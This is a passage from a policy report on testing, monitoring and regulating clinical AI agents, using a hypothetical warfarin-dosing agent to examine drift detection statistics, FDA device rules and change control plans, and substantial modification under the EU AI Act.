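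### Repeating the tests

Shah and colleagues provide the best example of repeated benchmarking, which FDA also considers in its discussion paper. They tested Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of patient visits into notes for the medical record. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits, and each of seven versions of Hyperscribe then produced ten notes per case.

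The baseline and three versions with revised prompts or structure had almost the same median score, between 83.3% and 84.0%. When the team moved to newer foundation models, the median rose to 94.7%, and the score that three-quarters of the notes exceeded rose from 58.5% to 81.0%. This model update helped, but it changed the score far more than the manufacturer's own edits did, which is a good reason to rerun the tests after every update.

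Each version cost about $3,600 to test, which is cheap for a medical product, but preparing the criteria took 919 hours of clinicians' time. The clinicians found treatment plans, including changes of medication, especially hard to turn into scoring criteria, so a dosing agent may be hard to test this way. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so running each test case once is not enough to detect a moderate decline in its success rate. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a 10-percentage-point fall takes about 100 runs of each scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. Testing 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model.

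*AgentAssay* cut the number of runs by 78% with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear. It can also return "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell. It seems sensible for a regulator to require this option, because a small test that finds no significant decline is weak evidence that none occurred.

Many manufacturers use another AI model, called a judge, to score the agent's answers, and the judge's supplier may update it too. A falling score could then mean a worse agent or a stricter judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tells the two apart by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of answers that humans have already scored. Changes in the agent can't affect those answers, so if the judge scores them differently, the judge has changed. In one experiment, this method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the agent.

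### Statistical alarms

Between rounds of testing, the manufacturer can check the traces for changes in how the agent uses tools. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that measures, among other things, how often an agent calls each tool in successive periods and how much its sequences of calls differ.

Suppose the interaction database normally receives 20% of the warfarin agent's calls, and the manufacturer wants an alarm if that share rises to 25%. To keep the observations roughly independent, it draws one call at random from each case. The standard formula for the number of cases in each period is

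*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With 0.20 and 0.25, the result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 cases before and 1,100 after. A hospital with 50 warfarin cases a day would need 22 days of data after the change.

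Smaller shifts and rarer events need many more cases:

| What the manufacturer wants to detect | Before | After | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in one tool's share of calls | 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| Smaller rise in the same share | 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| More skipped interaction checks | 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| More serious injuries | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

These figures assume that cases are independent, but hospital cases often aren't, because one doctor's requests resemble each other, as do repeated visits by the same patient. A common correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,100 cases become about 2,100, although the increase may be smaller if the same doctors appear in both periods. Correlation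 also weakens tests before release. If the 30 surgical cases were really 10 patients tested three times each, and the agent always handled a given patient the same way, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26% instead of 10%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors should look for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones, which is more realistic but more complicated.

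The formula also assumes that the manufacturer tests the data only once. A dashboard that repeats the test whenever a new case arrives is more likely to raise a false alarm at some point. When Li ran a common version of this procedure on data in which nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams, despite a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

Li recommends tests that stay valid however often anyone checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The manufacturer can check the stake after every case and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

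Watching several tools at once causes a similar problem. If the manufacturer tested eight tools separately at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, it would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% equally among the eight tests keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of cases needed from 1,100 to about 1,800. Setting thresholds from too little data can cause far more false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 signals, in which thresholds were chosen to give no false alarms on two series of past data. On new data in which nothing had changed, at least one signal raised an alarm 98.5% of the time.

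### Changed tool use and harm to patients

An alarm may correctly detect a change in behaviour that is harmless. The warfarin agent will probably query the interaction database more often in winter, when doctors prescribe more antibiotics, as it should. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting when an agent's stored memories have changed its behaviour, measures changed actions and changed outcomes separately, because a different action doesn't by itself show that the outcome changed.

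The reverse case is more dangerous. An agent can use the same tools in the same proportions as a careful one, yet run the dose calculator before the interaction check and never go back to adjust the dose. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computing tasks, illustrates how much an overall tool count can miss. When two models attempted the same task, they used fairly similar mixes of programs but shared, on average, only 18% of their specific tool uses.

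An agent can also be consistently wrong, and an alarm based on variation would not catch such mistakes. In Mehta's experiment, agents behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model. About 30% of the hard questions in this group were mis-scored because the agent had worded a correct answer differently, but the rest were real mistakes.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that occasionally returned a corrupted result. The models often quietly replaced the bad number with the right one without calling the calculator again. Software that searched the traces for a second call recorded these results as unchecked, even though the model had corrected the error.

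The manufacturer therefore has to follow patients as well as traces. Serious injuries matter most, but detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 takes 23,500 cases in each period, and patients would suffer in the meantime. More frequent signs are more practical, such as whether the patient's next INR is in range or how often doctors reject the proposed dose. However, a doctor who trusts the agent too much will accept bad doses, and an INR may be out of range because the patient forgot to take the tablets. Even so, if skipped interaction checks and out-of-range INRs rise together after a new version is released, the manufacturer has good reason to suspend that version and investigate.

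### Validating the whole agent

*Beyond Component Testing* reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar autonomous systems. The largest group, 105 papers, deals mainly with how agents behave on tasks. Only 14 deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, which a regulator needs to know about a product that keeps changing.

*MedCTA* (2026) shows that testing a model together with its tools can reveal errors in both choosing and using them. It tested 18 models on 107 clinical tasks with five working tools, and scored their choice of tools, the inputs they gave them, the steps they took and their final answers. Even leading models often stopped too early or picked the wrong tool. Giving them the correct sequence of tools improved the results a great deal but still left errors, so their use of the tools was unreliable too. Clinicians had checked the tasks, which included scans,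 pathology slides and reports, but the agents were not treating real patients.

Several broader frameworks have even less evidence. *VITAL* draws on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and scores an agent's risk by its autonomy, how easily people can reverse and understand its actions, and its likely effect on patients. Burugupalli and colleagues demonstrated the method on four uses in drug development, such as choosing trial sites, but did not measure whether it catches more failures. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, report that their scheme for managing a hospital's agents reduces incidents by 56% to 63%. That figure comes from a simulation in which they assumed the probability of each incident and of detecting it, so it is weak evidence about real hospitals. *AgentAssay* ran real models 7,605 times, but on tasks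 in online shopping, customer support and programming, not healthcare.

Hyperscribe is the clearest case of a whole product that its makers tested repeatedly on real patient data and monitored in use. Over three months, the share of clinicians' comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, although there were only 107 comments in all. But Hyperscribe writes up visits in fixed stages, so it has less freedom to choose its own steps than the warfarin agent. The emergency-care agent MIRA had much more freedom, but in its tests another language model played the patients.

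Fan and colleagues recommend silent deployment as one of the steps between benchmarks and clinical use. The agent works on live cases, but doctors don't see its proposals. This would test the warfarin agent on the hospital's usual mix of patients, with real documents and tool failures, and the agent's doses could be compared with the doctors'. Silent deployment can't show how doctors would respond to the agent's advice, or what would happen to patients who took the doses it proposed.

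## Premarket review and change control plans in United States law

Before selling the warfarin agent in the United States, its manufacturer must work out whether it legally counts as a device. If it does, FDA normally has to review it before it is sold, and the manufacturer must seek another review before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA agree to some of those changes in advance.

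### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless the Act excludes it. Congress added several exclusions in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and the storage or display of certain results.

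The exclusion that matters most here covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide on a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
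3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient or carer.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The warfarin agent probably analyses only medical information. FDA treats a single laboratory result, such as one INR, as medical information. A series of results can be a pattern, and FDA's examples of devices include software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated blood tests over 24 hours. But its examples of non-devices include software that analyses a patient's blood glucose results and suggests next steps. INR tests taken weeks apart seem closer to the glucose results.

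The agent's single proposed dose is more of a problem, because FDA considers software to go beyond supporting a professional when it gives a specific treatment output or directive. A ranked list of dosing options would be legally safer.

FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that FDA did not say such software meets the legal condition, and that the agency may change its position. The software is still a device. There may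 also be more than one appropriate dose for the 74-year-old patient, since two competent doctors might reduce her warfarin by slightly different amounts.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance matters. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. They note that the 2022 version clearly treated software with a single, specific recommendation as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Both views can be right, since most decision support is treated much as before, but the developer of an agent that proposes one treatment now has an argument for avoiding review that was not available in 2022.

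That argument works only if the doctor can also review the basis for the agent's advice. FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software and what data it relied on. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information for each patient. The manufacturer of a fixed calculator can explain its method once, but the warfarin agent may arrive at each dose in a different way, so the doctor would need to see which tools it called and which documents it read. If the agent skipped the interaction check, the doctor could not tell from an explanation based on age and INR. A manufacturer that built its agent on another company's foundation model may also be unable to describe the data used to develop that model.

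The condition also rules out urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. An agent might therefore be exempt from device regulation when it adjusts a stable patient's dose, but not when it advises on a patient who is bleeding.

The manufacturer thus has some control over whether FDA reviews its product, because it could design the agent to offer several doses, show its sources and exclude emergencies. The rest of the warfarin example assumes that the agent proposes a single dose and that FDA regulates it as a device.

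### Three routes to market

FDA divides devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). According to the Congressional Research Service, most AI devices so far have been Class II. There are three main routes through premarket review:

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one: it has the same intended use, and any new technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness |
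| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no suitable device for comparison | The rules for all devices, alone or with special controls for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Clinical and other evidence gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |

The warfarin agent's manufacturer might file a 510(k) comparing the agent with a dose calculator that uses a fixed formula. The intended use could well be the same. But the agent, unlike the calculator, might check for interactions in some cases and not in others, so FDA would have good reason to find that it raises different questions. The manufacturer would also struggle to find a more similar device to compare it with. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had authorised any device based on generative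 AI.

De Novo is therefore the more likely route. Paulsen (2024), an FDA official, says in the presentation *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* that generative AI devices may need De Novo review and that FDA could attach special controls, such as a plan for monitoring performance. FDA has set similar requirements for Sepsis ImmunoScore, AI software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They include clinical performance tests before sale and a plan for managing performance afterwards. Special controls apply to a whole type of device, so the first dosing agent to take this route would partly determine the rules for its competitors.

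### When a change needs a new review

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US system evaluates a device at one point in time, with the expectation that it will stay largely the same. The manufacturer of a device with a 510(k) must submit a new one before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, requiring a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

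The manufacturer makes the first judgement about which changes qualify. It records the others in its quality system, the documented procedures for designing, making and correcting its products.

That judgement is hard to make for an agent because, as Faghih and colleagues found, a single sentence in a tool's description can change which tools it chooses. Most edits to the warfarin agent's tool descriptions probably won't have that effect, but the manufacturer can't tell which ones will without testing them. If it asked FDA about every edit that could matter, it would be filing constantly.

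The rule doesn't apply when an agent selects or skips tools at run time, because nobody has modified the device. An unannounced update to the foundation model is a modification, but the manufacturer learns of it too late to file beforehand.

### Approval for changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Act, which lets manufacturers avoid some of these repeated submissions. A manufacturer with an authorised PCCP needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that follows the plan. The device must keep its intended use, and a device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to the device FDA compared it with. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers all kinds of devices. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025),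 the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that plans are optional.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and also applies the idea to De Novo requests. Unlike the statute, the guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The details below come from the December 2024 text.

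Suppose the warfarin agent's manufacturer expects to replace its interaction database with a more complete one next year.

The manufacturer would list this change in the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, and give the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. It would also state how often such changes will happen, whether software or a person will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA allows local versions if the manufacturer explains what conditions at a hospital would justify them. It recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

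The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, any retraining of the model, performance evaluation, and the release of the update to users. The manufacturer must choose the acceptance criteria in advance. If the agent fails them with the new database, and the change itself is the cause, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old database.

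FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, to guard against gradual decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be up to two percentage points worse, five updates that each lowered performance by one point would all pass, and the agent would end up five points worse than the one FDA reviewed. The third update would fail a comparison with the original that used the same margin.

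The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, considers how the changes affect each other, and estimates their combined effect. For the warfarin agent, the manufacturer might find that the new database returns much longer replies, which push older INR results out of the text the model can read. The agent could then propose a worse dose even though neither the database nor the model is faulty.

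### What a plan may include

FDA lists three types of change that may suit a plan:

- The manufacturer may improve the device's measured performance, for example by retraining its model on new data of the same kind.
- It may add new sources of the same input, a few new types of input such as the patient's age, or compatible hardware and software.
- It may adapt the device to a particular group within the patients for whom FDA has already authorised it.

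Every change in the plan should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must be able to verify it. The plan cannot include changes to the intended use. FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions in more detail, to be too hard to assess in advance.

The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical products, including the following four:

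| Product | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | The manufacturer wants to claim that the software now predicts instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses pictures of skin lesions | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
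| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining improves the settings for patients with a particular condition | The manufacturer does the same retraining but checks the results against a different reference standard |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining improves detection, and the software works with more X-ray machines | It also detects collapsed lungs |

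A change that improves performance can still fall outside the plan. The intensive-care software gained a useful new ability without losing sensitivity, and the X-ray software detected collapsed lungs as accurately as it detected misplaced tubes. Both manufacturers would still need a new submission, because FDA had not agreed to those uses or to tests for them.

The ventilator example is the strictest. FDA had authorised that exact change, but the plan no longer covered it because the manufacturer couldn't obtain the reference standard it had promised to use. Similarly, if the warfarin agent's manufacturer promised to test updates against the judgement of three specialists in blood clotting, the plan would not cover an update tested against two specialists and an AI judge.

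FDA says that deviating from a change control plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer may, however, choose not to make a planned change, or submit it for ordinary review instead.

### Labels and versions

FDA recommends that the device's labelling tell users that it has a predetermined change control plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After each update, the manufacturer should tell users what it changed, how the device now performs and what data it used, through revised instructions or a version history. The manufacturer should leave out changes it has not yet made, because a doctor might think the agent already had them. Public summaries of the authorisation should describe the planned changes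 and the tests they must pass.

The plan has its own title and version number, which FDA cites in the authorisation letter. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. In the FDA webinar, a policy analyst explained that a plan applies only to the version of the device it was authorised with. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must seek authorisation for the new device and establish the plan again.

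When competitors use the device as the comparison for their own 510(k), section 515C requires them to use the version FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise they could rely on improvements that FDA had never examined in a finished device. Once FDA clears the updated version in a later submission, competitors can use that one.

These rules suit a product with numbered releases. For an agent, the version number would have to identify the whole configuration at a given time, not just the program. FDA also asks how users will see version information when they read the device's output. With that information, a doctor reading a warfarin proposal could tell whether it came from before or after an update.

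### Tools that are not devices

The warfarin agent's proposal may depend on four tools, but only the dose calculator would be likely to count as a device if a supplier sold the tools separately to doctors. The patient record lookup would probably fall under the exclusion for electronic records. FDA's examples of non-devices also include software that reports known drug interactions and software that matches a patient's details to clinical guidelines, provided that doctors can review the basis for the results.

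For products that combine device functions with other functions, FDA's policy is to review the device function and consider the others insofar as they could affect its safety or effectiveness. In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, FDA extends this policy to later changes by asking manufacturers how the other functions could affect the modified device. FDA could therefore ask what happens to the warfarin dose when the interaction database is slow, wrong or unavailable, without regulating the database as a separate product.

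It is less clear that a tool inside an agent is a separate function. FDA defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". When the agent queries the interaction database only to work out a dose, the query has no separate purpose for the doctor, and the database looks more like a component of the dosing function. The Act's definition of a device includes components. Either way, the manufacturer of the finished agent has to show that the combination works.

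The decision-support exclusion also depends on a health professional reviewing what the software recommends. A doctor who reads a warning from a drug-interaction database can notice that it names the wrong drug. When an agent queries the database, the warning goes to a language model, and the doctor may see only the final dose. The case for leaving the database unregulated is therefore weaker when its output goes to another program, even if the supplier hasn't changed the database.

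The supplier of a non-device tool has no duty to consult FDA before changing it. FDA accepts that a predetermined change control plan may cover updates to some third-party software, such as operating systems and cloud infrastructure, but the device manufacturer must still test its product with the new version. Whether the manufacturer can do so depends on its contract with the supplier.

### Knowing the change and controlling its timing

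A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) requires a manufacturer to know a planned change well enough to describe it to FDA, and to control when the change reaches patients so that the manufacturer can test it first.

If the manufacturer wants to replace the interaction database or add a dosing protocol, it can often write the change into its change control plan, test it on a private copy of the agent and release it after it passes. Switching to a new foundation model is harder. FDA's protocol assumes that the manufacturer knows how the model will be retrained and on what data, and can keep the test data out of the training data. A company that rents its model may know none of this. It can keep its own test cases private, but it would have to persuade FDA that good results on them make up for not knowing how the supplier built the model.

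If the supplier updates the model without notice, the manufacturer can't test the new version before it is used, even if the plan covers that update. Suppose the plan allows any newer version that passes 500 dosing cases. If the supplier switches versions overnight, patients receive doses from an untested model the next morning. FDA counts it as a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, so the manufacturer might be in breach because of the supplier's update.

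A contract that fixes the model version solves much of this problem. The manufacturer could also have the orchestration layer stop proposing doses whenever a tool reports an unfamiliar version number, and run a cheap check, like the one by Chauvin and colleagues, for unannounced changes to the model. Hospitals could keep new documents in a holding area until the agent has passed its tests with them. All these measures give the manufacturer control over changes that others make.

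Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) do not apply to an agent's selection of tools at run time, because they cover modifications to a device and run-time selection isn't one. If each new sequence of calls were a modification, the manufacturer would have to validate it before the agent could use it, while the patient waited. Run-time selection belongs in the original review, where FDA can examine how often the agent chooses badly. Run-time selection does arguably resemble the automatic changes that FDA is willing to consider, some of which may differ between patients. Paulsen says that for such adaptive devices FDA would look at how specific the changes are, what limits the plan places on them, and how the manufacturer will monitor performance at different hospitals, which are sensible questions to ask about an agent too.

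### A class of tools and a test

The manufacturer could define a class of tools, such as "databases of drug interactions that cover every medicine this hospital stocks", rather than name every future tool. It could also define a test that the agent must pass with each new tool in that class.

FDA's guidance supports this idea. Its examples are hypothetical, but they show that FDA will consider a plan that defines changes by their properties. The plan for the skin-lesion software sets minimum specifications for the camera and a minimum performance for the software, and the manufacturer may add any smartphone that satisfies both, instead of only phones named in the plan. The X-ray example likewise allows additional machines.

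For the warfarin agent, such a plan could require the database to return the severity of each interaction in a fixed format, give the date of its last revision, and keep old versions available. The manufacturer would then test the whole agent with the new database on cases where an interaction matters, where none exists, and where the database fails to respond. This fits the guidance, which calls for tests of the entire device after each change and after several changes together.

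The comparison with cameras works less well in other respects. The skin-lesion software always uses the phone's camera, but the agent decides whether to use a tool, and adding one may change how it uses the others. Testing the new tool by itself would miss such effects. The number of possible catalogues also doubles with each optional tool, so a plan that permits ten optional tools permits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 catalogues, more than the manufacturer could realistically test. The manufacturer could instead ask permission to replace one database with another, which keeps the number of tools the same, or set a low limit on additions.

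A plan that covers a class of tools also gives the manufacturer many chances to pass. Suppose the plan requires the agent to handle 300 interaction cases without a failure each time the manufacturer tries a new tool. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). If the manufacturer tries ten tools that all leave the agent with this failure rate, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require about 530 cases per tool. If the same cases were reused, the manufacturer could also gradually adjust its prompts to suit them. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they use test data more than once.

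Some tools would fall outside any reasonable class. A calculator for a different blood thinner would extend the agent's intended use. A tool that reads the patient's genetic data, which can help predict how much warfarin someone needs, would introduce a new type of input, much as the heat-sensing camera did. FDA allows only limited changes of that kind.

Defining a class of tools also does not solve the problem of timing, because a database that passes its test in March may be different in April. The manufacturer would have to keep using the tested version and repeat the test before accepting an update. An agent that finds new tools on the internet while treating a patient could meet this requirement only if software automatically tested each tool before the agent used it. FDA says it will consider automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them, but none of the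 examples in its guidance includes an automatic change.

A change control plan that covers a class of tools seems workable if the manufacturer adds or replaces the tools itself, gives each one a narrow job, fixes its version and tests the whole agent. Such a plan would spare the manufacturer many submissions. It would not cover a catalogue that suppliers can change at any time, and FDA has not yet said how it would apply this kind of plan to an agent.

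### Guidance that is still a draft

FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their lives and on what manufacturers should submit for review. The draft is broader than the guidance on PCCPs and includes advice on transparency and bias. FDA had not finalised it by 2 October 2026. It was on FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, although MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre said in April that a final version was planned. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

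The same list includes new draft guidance on generative AI, which is also the subject of the agency's August 2026 discussion paper. In the meantime, the warfarin agent's manufacturer can ask FDA for feedback on a proposed plan before submitting it. FDA encourages this, but it authorises a plan only when it authorises the device.

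## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The warfarin agent's manufacturer must also satisfy the AI Act to sell it in Europe. The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its provider, and an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, its deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, so the cost of keeping an agent up to date in Europe depends heavily on how authorities interpret that term.

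Nannini and colleagues think legislators chose not to give agents their own legal category because they wanted a definition that would survive changes in technology. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment, which easily covers an agent. The provider's duties depend mainly on what the agent is for.

### Two routes to high risk

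Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The MDR is one of those laws, so the warfarin agent is high-risk if a notified body must assess it.

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk because of its field of use. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It omits most medical uses but includes the triage of emergency patients, so an agent that decides which patients a hospital sees first could qualify both under Annex III and as a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled that the provider of a system that qualifies both ways must follow the procedure in device law. If a system is covered only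 by Annex III, its provider can argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it merely prepares material for a human assessment, but this exemption does not apply to regulated products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret both routes. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission reads the condition about outside assessment broadly. A product can meet it even if the maker does its own assessment, as long as the maker must apply harmonised standards. These are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with its laws.

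Classifying an agent is harder when nobody has fixed its purpose in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a general assistant that gains tools and planning abilities and then contributes to high-risk tasks that nobody assigned. The Act ties duties to a purpose that somebody chose, so it is unclear who would be responsible.

Splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts is unlikely to help a company avoid the rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Splitting may even multiply the work, because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, sub-agents sold separately may each count as a system and need their own assessment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a provider also cannot avoid the rules simply by asserting that it excludes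 high-risk uses.

### What the provider must show

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, test it on suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and have a quality management system. For a medical device, the assessment under device law covers these requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems assess compliance themselves.

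Two of the requirements are directly relevant to agents. Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout its life. The provider must declare the levels of accuracy in the instructions. Article 12 requires automatic logs that help to identify, among other things, situations that may result in a substantial modification. A log of the warfarin agent's final doses would be of little help, because it would not show that the agent had stopped consulting the interaction database.

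### The definition in Article 3(23)

A substantial modification is a change to an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
2. It is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

As in the United States, an agent's choice of tools at run time is not a change to the system, and the initial assessment should cover it.

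The definition does not depend on who makes the change, so it can cover an update by the foundation model's supplier. But it covers only changes to the system itself. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance. The scores for elderly patients become more accurate, but the ward system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The warfarin agent could also perform worse if a hospital's laboratory software began to report results differently. Whether that is a change to the agent would depend on whether the manufacturer had defined the laboratory software as part of its system.

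The condition about compliance is the hardest to apply. Suppose an edit to a tool description makes an agent skip 0.4% of interaction checks instead of 0.2%. The Act sets no numerical limit on errors, so the agent may comply both before and after the edit. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more broadly to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On the broad reading, almost any edit to an agent could qualify. The accuracy declared in the manufacturer's instructions would be a more practical threshold, because an edit that takes the agent below that level clearly affects compliance.

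It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) does not require an increase in risk. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product law, has a narrower test for software updates. An update counts only if it alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not anticipate, and changes the hazard or raises the risk. The newer foundation models that improved Hyperscribe's notes might not meet that test, unless they also made new kinds of mistake. Schnurr recommends that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, adopt criteria that include new or heightened risks and significant changes in behaviour.

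Under the Blue Guide, the maker does not have to repeat tests after a substantial modification for anything the change does not affect. This saves less work with an agent, because a new tool can alter how the agent uses the tools it already has.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification, and Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether they have. The wording of Article 3(23) arguably already supports assessing updates together, because it refers to the initial assessment and not to the previous version. FDA guards against gradual decline by asking for comparisons with the original device. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, would benefit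 from this approach, but the argument is reasonable on its merits.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe in detail the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that will keep it compliant. It must also contain dated and signed test reports, including reports on the planned changes, and an account of the relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life.

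The warfarin agent's model does not learn after sale, so Article 43(4) does not obviously help a manufacturer that wants to replace the interaction database. The manufacturer probably doesn't need it, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned from the definition of substantial modification, whether or not the system learns. Article 43(4) can then be read as a clarification for changes that happen by themselves, rather than as superfluous, since recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

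The result resembles a US predetermined change control plan, with some important differences:

| | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Any device that needs a 510(k) or premarket approval; FDA also accepts plans with De Novo requests | Any high-risk AI system, with an explicit rule for systems that keep learning |
| What the maker writes | A description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment | A detailed description of the changes, the measures that keep the system compliant, and test reports |
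| Who examines it | FDA | A notified body for most AI devices; the provider itself for most Annex III systems |
| Change of purpose | Not allowed | Arguably allowed if the initial assessment covered the new purpose |
| Worked examples | Several in FDA's guidance | The AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 |

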